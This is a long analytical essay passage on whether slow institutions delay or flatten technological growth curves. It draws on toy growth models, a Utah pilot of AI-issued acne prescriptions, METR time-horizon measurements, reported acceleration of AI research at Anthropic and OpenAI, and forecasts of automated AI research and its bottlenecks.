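In some fields, the law limits how intensively anyone may use a technology. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), an adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone, and within 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the system can choose only pre-approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

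Physicians check its decisions in three stages, which ABC News reports from the company's own announcement:

| Stage | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
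| Later patients | A physician reviews 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | – |

ASCO AI in Oncology reports closer checks in the later stages, with daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. To move up a stage, the company must show at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious harm to patients, and get the state's written approval. The third stage can therefore begin on 28 December 2026 at the earliest.

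None of this requires the software to improve. Nolla says that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations before the launch, and its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested over 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The state wants evidence from live use, which takes time to gather for statistical reasons rather than out of habit. If none of the first 600 patients comes to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as one in 200 by the usual statistical standard. Ruling out rarer harms requires more patients, however capable the system is. A larger pilot would enrol them sooner but would also expose more people to a still unknown risk.

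Utah has moved fast on AI compared with the pace of factory electrification. The legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024. The office can agree to adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product during a supervised test. The agency that regulates the field must also agree, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Deseret News (2026) reported in January that the office had approved a pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. First prescriptions followed nine months later.

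Kurzweil expected competition to get around slow institutions, and here it partly does, because a company can start in whichever state is willing. But a state can relax only its own rules, and federal rules apply in every state. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration review, and whether federal law allows an AI system to prescribe at all.

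A chart of when technologies were first used would count AI prescribing as already in use in the United States, but it began with only a hundred acne patients, and two physicians were involved in every decision. The company wants to extend it to teenagers and eventually to infections such as influenza, but the current agreement covers only adults with acne and expires in October 2027.

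## When does slow absorption delay a curve, and when does it flatten it?

American factories took about forty years to make good use of electricity, but they eventually did. Any amount of change can follow a long lag, so evidence that society is slow is not enough to establish More's argument. Slow absorption may only delay growth, moving the same curve to a later date. It may permanently lower the growth rate, so that the gap to the faster curve widens every year. Or it may flatten the curve, with growth slowing almost to a stop.

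Some simple models show what determines whether slow absorption delays a curve or flattens it. Their numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimated from data. D is the technology available, and A is the part of it that society has absorbed, measured in the same units.

### When invention does not wait for society

Suppose that each year people take up a fixed fraction λ of the technology they have not yet absorbed:

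dA/dt = λ(D − A)

D grows regardless of A, as in Kurzweil's example of Intel and the farmer who ploughs with an ox. If D doubles every two years and λ is 0.1, A settles at about 22 per cent of D, the level D had reached 4.3 years earlier. A then also doubles every two years. On a logarithmic chart the two curves are parallel lines, so the lag delays A's curve without flattening it.

The lag is short, even though society absorbs only a tenth of its backlog a year, because people in this model take up a little of every new technology at once, and in a fast boom the newest technology soon outweighs everything older. For A to trail by 20 years, the longest delay More suggested in 2002, λ would have to be about 0.0003. A fixed waiting time is a more natural way to get a long delay. If nothing enters use until ten years after its invention, A is only 1/32 of D, but it still doubles every two years.

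More's late catch-up requires λ to rise. If λ rose from 0.1 to 1, A would climb from 22 to 74 per cent of D, growing faster than the technology itself until it reached 74 per cent.

The lag matters more if D is hyperbolic. The table uses the hyperbola from the first section (p = 2, infinite in year 50), with λ = 0.1 and both quantities starting at 1.

| Time left before the blow-up date | Available technology, D | Absorbed technology, A |
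|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 | 3.0 |
| 1 year | 50 | 10 |
| 1 day | 18,000 | 38 |
| 1 second | 1.6 billion | 95 |

Near the end, each time the remaining time halves, D doubles while A gains only about 3.5 units. A would look almost flat on the same chart as D, but the transition would not be gentle for people living through it, because the technology in use would increase almost fourfold between a year before the blow-up and the day before.

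The result also depends on the exponent p. If p is 1.55, Roodman's estimate for world output, D rises more steeply as the blow-up date approaches, and A rises too. Each halving of the time left multiplies A by about 1.8. If p is above 2, A is still finite on the blow-up date.

### When invention does wait

Inventors often need the rest of society to have adopted earlier inventions. A drug company can't learn from patients until hospitals use its drug, and a chipmaker needs customers to pay for the next factory. To represent this, let invention depend on absorbed technology:

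dD/dt = kA

With instant absorption, technology doubles every two years when k = 0.35. With λ at 0.1, it doubles about every 4.9 years. Ten doublings then take 49 years instead of 20, and the gap keeps growing, so slow absorption here lowers the growth rate rather than adding a fixed delay.

Society looks more up to date in this case. A settles at 41 per cent of D, compared with 22 per cent when invention grew faster, because there is less new technology to absorb. A small gap between what is possible and what people do can therefore be a sign that slow adoption is holding back invention.

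Speeding up the inventors alone also has a limited effect. If k rises tenfold, growth becomes only 3.8 times as fast.

The 4.9-year lag is relative to an imaginary world in which people adopt everything at once. Real growth figures already include any such lag, so a forecast based on them needs lowering only if absorption slows. For example, if technology doubles every two years when the absorption rate λ is 0.1, halving λ lengthens the doubling time to about 2.7 years.

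A lag of this kind delays a blow-up but does not remove it. Suppose that invention depends on A² instead of A, with k back at 0.02. Technology then becomes infinite in year 50 if absorption is instant, and in about year 97 if λ is 0.1. The same holds for any exponent above 1, because the lag does not change which growth laws produce a blow-up.

A minimum waiting time before inventions can be used removes the singularity, although *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can still be faster than exponential. If invention depends on the square of the technology level, A², and nothing is usable for ten years, a level of 1,000 can rise to at most 201,000 in the following decade, which is finite but not a plateau.

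To flatten the curve, slow absorption also has to affect the loop that drives growth, and there may be several such loops. Sandberg describes a model in which output pays for new capital, capital helps produce ideas, and ideas raise output. Together these links can cause a blow-up with a constant population, even when neither capital nor ideas would do so alone. If slow absorption weakens only one link, the rest may still be strong enough to cause a blow-up.

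### Caps on the speed of change

Some processes have a maximum speed. Even with unlimited food, people can have only so many children, so *1960* assumes that population can at most double each generation. Institutions may have similar limits. A company might be able to reorganise only a tenth of its departments a year without chaos, however good the new software is.

A limit on percentage growth turns any steeper curve into an exponential. If x follows the same hyperbola but can't grow by more than 10 per cent a year, it reaches the limit in year 40, when x is 5. It then grows exponentially, reaching 13.6 in year 50, when the original hyperbola becomes infinite, and about 2,000 in year 100.

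A limit on the absolute amount of change is much more restrictive. If x can gain at most one unit a year, it rises in a straight line from about year 43 and reaches only 64 in year 100. By then it is growing by less than 2 per cent a year, and the percentage keeps falling.

A drug regulator whose fixed staff can review only a fixed number of applications imposes an absolute limit. If the staff grows with the industry, the regulator imposes a percentage limit instead, and growth can stay exponential.

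A ceiling on the level of technology itself produces an S-curve. Slow absorption creates such a ceiling only if there is some amount of technology that society will never exceed. A slow approval process doesn't set that kind of limit, though a permanent ban might.

### Can "a simple resistive term" remove any singularity?

Benford told Vinge in 1998 that resistance could remove any singularity. He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt the few who raced ahead.

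The most obvious resistive term is friction proportional to size:

dx/dt = x² − cx

If x starts above c, the growth term is larger than the friction and the gap widens as x rises, so x still becomes infinite. If x starts below c, it shrinks towards zero. If x starts exactly at c, it stays there, but any small disturbance sends it towards either infinity or zero.

For the 2 per cent hyperbola, which starts at x = 1, friction of 1 per cent a year delays the blow-up from year 50 to year 69, and friction of 1.9 per cent delays it to year 158. At 2 per cent x stays at 1, and above that it declines. No strength of this friction makes x rise and then level off.

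For that, the resistance has to increase faster than the drive. Replace the friction by a cubic term:

dx/dt = 0.02x² − 0.0002x³

At the start, the resistance is 1 per cent of the drive. At x = 100 the two are equal and growth stops. If the resistance also grew as x², it would prevent the blow-up only if it were at least as strong as the drive from the start.

So Benford was right that a simple term can remove the infinity, but it has to be the right kind of term, and even then the change may not be gradual. In the cubic example, x rises from 10 to 99 between years 46 and 54 and then barely moves, so an observer would see a sudden transformation followed by a plateau. Such a curve is compatible with the Singularity Vinge had in mind, since he never claimed that anything would become infinite.

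The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that the resistance would last, asking in a mailing-list post, *Singularity*, what would happen if a superintelligence could get around the obstacles, or if the interruptions were only temporary. A temporary interruption would only delay the curve. If a crisis halts growth completely for five years and then ends, the hyperbola resumes from where it stopped and goes to infinity in year 55, five years late.

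Nielsen found another idea in Benford's comment more useful, that individuals and large groups may change on different timescales. Benford expected that most of humanity would not take part. In that case, a few people or firms might be on a very steep curve even while the average stayed low.

### The slowest essential task

A weak link is a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits the whole process. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and machines make 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs about 9 times faster. Even if the machines did their part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, which is only 10 times faster.

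Suppose instead that the fast part doubles in speed every two years, while the slow part improves by 2 per cent a year.

| Year | Speed of the fast 90 per cent | Speed of the slow 10 per cent | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1.5 | 14.7 |
| 40 | about a million | 2.2 | 22 |

The work as a whole speeds up by about 32 per cent a year for the first five years, but by only 2 per cent a year after year 20. This is the clearest way for slow institutions to produce the Surge that More described in 2012, which rises steeply and then tails off. The technology never slows down, but the remaining work is increasingly the part it has not improved.

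Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this idea to a whole economy. They treat output as the result of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, meaning that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. An abundance of one task then can't make up for a shortage of another, just as unlimited diagnoses can't make up for a hospital's lack of surgeons. Automated tasks become cheap, so people spend a shrinking share of their income on them and most of it on the tasks that are still scarce. They point out that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, whereas power stations have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits.

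Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − s), the same rule as for the 100-day project. The table applies the formula to the paper's estimates for software and for all cognitive work, and to a more extreme case.

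| What becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 per cent of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything but the last 5 per cent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3, which makes the gains small. The bottom row shows how much the gains depend on that choice. The formula also leaves the remaining tasks unchanged, but output would rise further if displaced office workers became nurses and electricians.

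### When automation reaches the last task

In the 100-day project, making 90 per cent of the work 100 times faster made the whole project about 9 times faster. If the remaining tenth also becomes 100 times faster, the whole project becomes 100 times faster, so most of the increase in speed comes only when the last part of the work is sped up.

Jones and Tonetti find the same contrast in long-run growth. If people always have to do 5 per cent of tasks, output rises a great deal but remains finite, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a per cent a year. If machines take over every task, they can produce more machines and better ideas without human labour, and growth explodes. If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth may explode or settle down, depending on the details.

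How soon this happens depends on how fast machines improve relative to people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved faster than people by 3.6 percentage points a year in US business since 1950. If that gap continues, economic growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. For about 75 years, growth figures could not show whether 3 per cent of tasks will always need people or machines will eventually do everything, because growth looks the same in both cases.

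If every industry instead improves like the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

These forecasts rest on rough measurements. The estimates of how much work machines had taken over in each decade came from ChatGPT. If it overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the lead in US business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

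Weak links also don't always rule out an explosion before the last task is automated. Aghion and colleagues show that when σ is 1, output can become infinite even if only half of production tasks and half of research tasks are automated, provided ideas raise output strongly enough. When σ is below 1, a fixed set of human tasks prevents this.

The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously people take these bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts the bottlenecks and predicts that AI will improve very fast but have little effect on total growth for some time. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts much earlier automation and economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

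Charles Jones, who co-wrote both economic models, warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, since breaking one link can disable a whole chain. For example, a criminal who uses AI to attack the financial system doesn't have to wait for banks to reorganise.

### What More's argument needs

More's weak links would be institutions such as courts, regulators and company routines, whereas those of Jones and Tonetti are mostly tasks that machines can't yet do well. The arithmetic is the same, but an institutional weak link can disappear suddenly, so slow institutions can delay an abrupt change as well as prevent one. If machines do nine-tenths of a process 100 times faster but a law requires a person to do the last tenth, the whole process runs only about 9 times faster than before. If the legislature then repealed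 the law, the process could run 100 times faster.

Max More's 1998 Surge, in which change accelerates but never comes close to vertical, requires institutions to limit how fast the technology in use can grow. A lag outside the feedback loop that drives invention is not enough, because use eventually grows as fast as the technology. A lag inside the loop slows growth, but strong enough feedback still produces runaway growth. The Surge therefore requires either a firm limit on the rate of change or essential steps that nobody can skip or hurry. These limits must also apply to whatever drives invention, and they may not apply to AI research.

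The 2002 version requires less, since a lag that later shortens is enough to produce its late catch-up. The 2012 plateau requires the most, because either some essential tasks must stay slow permanently or resistance must grow at least as fast as the forces behind the technology. Habits and sunk costs meet neither condition, but political opposition might meet the second if each advance threatened more jobs and provoked a stronger reaction. Repeated surges are also possible. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which automation advances for 30 years, stops for 30 and then resumes, and growth rises and falls with it. But they choose the timing of the pauses themselves, so the simulation shows what waves would look like but not why they would occur.

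All these limits must also hold as the technology improves. Suppose that institutions can handle growth of only 1 per cent a year at first, half the initial rate of the 2 per cent hyperbola, but that better tools raise this limit in proportion to x. The equation becomes dx/dt = 0.01x², whose solution is another hyperbola. Institutions then halve the growth rate at every level of x, which delays the blow-up from year 50 to year 100 but does not prevent it.

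## Can AI-driven research outrun slow institutions?

More's Surge depends on slow institutions holding back whatever drives invention, but they may not hold back AI research. A laboratory that uses its own AI systems to build better ones needs chips, electricity, money and its own staff, but it doesn't have to wait for hospitals, courts or other companies to reorganise. If these systems speed up AI research enough, a few companies could produce superhuman machines while most of the economy is still learning to use the previous generation.

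This reply to More is about the speed of invention, but his 1998 argument was about how quickly social effects would follow. He allowed that superintelligence itself might appear suddenly. The two speeds need separate evidence, and by late 2026 there was far more evidence about the speed of invention.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems, produces the most widely used measurements. It pays skilled programmers and engineers to complete a large set of tasks and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The system's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures a task's difficulty in human working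 time. AI systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks, because the old set could no longer measure the best models reliably. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the November figure of 27 hours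 is close to the original forecast, though on different tasks.

A time horizon of 27 hours describes how AI does on a particular set of test tasks, not on every job that takes a person 27 hours. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can score. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so a professional who already knows the project would often be quicker. METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring covers the quality of the whole result and not just whether it passes automatic tests.

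METR's researchers fitted several curves to the models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. They rejected an S-curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data would lead to very different ceilings. Modis had the same difficulty in forecasting population. Getting a date from these data requires choosing a threshold, as Kurzweil did.

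### From 27 hours to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 is a 74-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings, which take about 22 months at 3.6 months each. By that calculation, an AI system could do a year's work as a single task by the autumn of 2028.

The date depends first on the doubling time. Between 2019 and 2025 time horizons doubled about every seven months, and a return to that pace would move the date to mid-2030. Small changes in the pace matter less. The date would be April 2029 if each doubling took 10 per cent longer than the last, and April 2028 if each took 10 per cent less time. In the second case growth would be hyperbolic, and the time horizon would become infinite in late 2029.

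The calculation also assumes that a year-long task is like a day-long one, only longer. METR counts something as one task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces. Much year-long work consists of doing many smaller jobs, deciding which to do next, and dealing with other people. Nobody has timed people on a large set of 2,000-hour tasks. Doing so would take years and be expensive.

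The success rate also matters, because a system that fails at half of its year-long projects is useful only if someone can tell which ones failed, and that may take a long time too.

The largest assumption is that real work resembles the tests. OpenAI has published figures on how its own researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a time horizon of roughly three hours at most, about a ninth of METR's figure.

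In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds a wider gap at higher reliability. Naam extends METR's results and estimates that in September 2026 the best models should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take 26.7 hours. This is 133 times the figure for work inside OpenAI, so the OpenAI figure must be about 12 minutes. Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation and not from METR's tests, because METR measured 27 hours only for a 50 per cent success rate. When Naam compared the same models, the ratio was still 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

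The table shows when each starting point would lead to 2,000 hours.

| Starting point in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, half the time (METR's tasks) | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| 3 hours, about half the time (OpenAI's research tasks) | September 2029 | May 2032 |
| 12 minutes, 80 per cent of the time (work inside OpenAI) | November 2030 | August 2034 |

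Naam would object to the lower rows, because the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. That is only four months of data from one company. The 80 per cent figure is also sensitive to bad tasks. If a quarter of researchers' requests are impossible as stated, for example because a file is missing, no system can succeed on more than 75 per cent of them.

A threshold other than 2,000 hours would give other dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had thought this required an 80 per cent time horizon of three years, but lowered the requirement to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Kokotajlo assumed a four-month doubling time, so this change alone brings the date forward by about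 six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come to see huge weaknesses in the method, as they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to automated coding.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked for eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

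The published estimate uses an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models did not cause it. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

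Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The index, like chess ratings, has no natural unit, so gaining points twice as fast does not mean intelligence is growing twice as fast.

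Anthropic had been more reserved in public. In August, its public Risk Report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put the factor below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

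Anthropic also reported, in a securities filing of October 2026, that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. The code contributed per engineer each day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February.

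The first figure shows who writes the code and the second shows how much code there is, but neither shows how much the code advances research. The third comes closest to measuring research, but Anthropic based it on ratings from its own models. Staff surveys also have problems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers.

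Engineers contributed 45 times as much code, but the models improved only about twice as fast. Some of the extra code probably has little value. The rest of the difference seems to come from weak links inside the laboratory, where people still choose what to work on and experiments still have to run.

OpenAI describes a similar mixture. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers work. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to be slower than these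 measures suggest, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Udinmwen reports that, in the November figures, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

### The forecasts for 2027

In *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which all this happens quickly, with AI taking over coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. This was their most likely year, although their median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75 per cent.

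METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the group's forecasts more than any other source. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

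Most of their methods extend a recent trend:

| What they extend | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try), in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| How much AI speeds up software research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
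| The group's own simulation, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are less independent than they look, since several rest on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of them. The mid-century forecasts had the same weakness when they drew on the same tables of ancient population. The earliest date needs particular caution because in August even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match the speed-up selects unusually fast histories, but the model could also be wrong in some other way. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error and reached no strong conclusion.

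Forecasts based on Anthropic's figures for the share of work led by Claude depend heavily on which curve is fitted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August reaches 50 per cent in early 2027 and 100 per cent a year later. An S-curve through the same two points passes 50 per cent in October 2026 and 90 per cent early in 2027. Neither curve shows whether the last few per cent will be much harder to automate.

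Kurzweil's date was 2045, Roodman's median was 2047, and Johansen and Sornette chose 2052. Forecasters still extend a curve to a threshold, but the current dispute is mostly about whether AI will take over AI research in 2027 or some years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and notes that there are many sceptics.

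Forecasting from growth curves has improved in two ways. The new curves track what AI systems can do, which is much closer to the predicted event than the price of a calculation or the size of the world economy. They also extend only a year or two past the data, and METR's record of time horizons goes back to 2019. However, the forecasts of 2027 depend on much more recent data, because the faster progress at Anthropic began only in October 2025. The forecasts have also been unstable, since the AI Futures Project moved its dates substantially earlier within three months.

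### From automated research to an explosion

Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, progress need not keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines that condition by dividing the feedback loop into three links:

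1. Better models do more and better research work.
2. More research work raises the total research effort, even if the amount of computing stays the same.
3. More research effort produces better models.

Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The third link also looks somewhat stronger, because some of the recent progress came from new training methods that made improvement easier.

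The second link is the main uncertainty, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. But a bottleneck could still appear later. If a fifth of the work depended entirely on computing power, research could never go more than five times as fast, and a twofold speed-up would still be well below that limit. Mowshowitz notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

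This bottleneck, a shortage of computing power for experiments, lies inside the laboratory and would slow invention even if every institution outside it adapted instantly. The institutions in More's argument would affect the loop less directly, through customers' spending, how fast others build chip factories and power stations, and any laws that restrict the research.

### Fast invention with slow effects

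The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limits: inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, organisations have to learn from real use, which they can't safely do at computer speed.

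In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan extended the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They still argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

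This is close to what More said in 1998, and it is compatible with much of the AI Futures Project's forecast. Lifland and colleagues define their later milestone as the point when AI *can* automate all white-collar work. If that happened before 2028, most offices could still be full of people in 2028 because managers, customers and regulators had not yet changed how they work. Both the forecast of the invention and the view of its effects held by Kapoor and his co-authors would then be correct.

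The main disagreement is about how much AI could do by itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Programmers can train an AI system on millions of coding problems because a computer can mark the answers immediately, but they can't train it the same way to decide which research direction is worth two years of work.

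Recent tests give this some support. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it in three that are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

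These results apply to inventing better AI as well as to its effects, since invention includes choosing research directions. But they describe the models of 2026, and METR found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so a gap today is weak evidence of a permanent limit. A laboratory can also make a lot of progress with models that lack good judgement, as long as a few experienced people supply that judgement and agents carry out the work.

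The benefits of electricity and computers were delayed until people redesigned factories and offices, and neither technology could help with the redesign. This makes the historical evidence a limited guide to AI, which might shorten the lag by planning a firm's new procedures, writing its software and training its staff. But AI could not make the staff trust one another, and More gave a lack of such trust as an example of why sales software fails.

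### Bottlenecks in science

Science is a useful place to look for the next bottleneck, because scientists adopted AI early and their work has clear stages. In September 2026 Codreanu and colleagues published *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The 637 American and British scientists they surveyed said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day.

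About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even while science speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to generate ten hypotheses a month and test eight. If it now generates thirty and tests twelve, its backlog grows nine times as fast, but it also tests 50% more hypotheses. If its researchers also choose better hypotheses from the longer list, the gain is larger. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, so it can't show how much testing has sped up.

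Publishing has met a similar bottleneck. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the website where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each person to two submissions a month. It called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152.

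The cap applies to each author, so total submissions can keep growing as more people submit. It also slows publication more than discovery. A laboratory that doesn't need outside readers can use its results the same day, but other scientists have to find the good papers among the rest before they can build on them. So AI may speed up research inside a well-staffed company more than it speeds up science as a shared activity.

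### Ways around slow institutions

Kurzweil expected competition to get around slow institutions, and competition among AI developers is already strong. Anthropic kept most of METR's key evidence secret to avoid speeding up its rivals. Caution in one country may not hold back another. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model.

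New firms can avoid the problem that delayed electrification, since they have no old equipment to write off and no habits to unlearn. A company founded around AI agents might need only a handful of employees. But if it starts with 0.1 per cent of a market and doubles its sales every year, it needs nine years to reach half the market. Software companies can grow much faster than that, but builders, hospitals and electricity suppliers usually can't, because they need sites, licences and equipment. Existing firms can also buy the newcomers or copy them.

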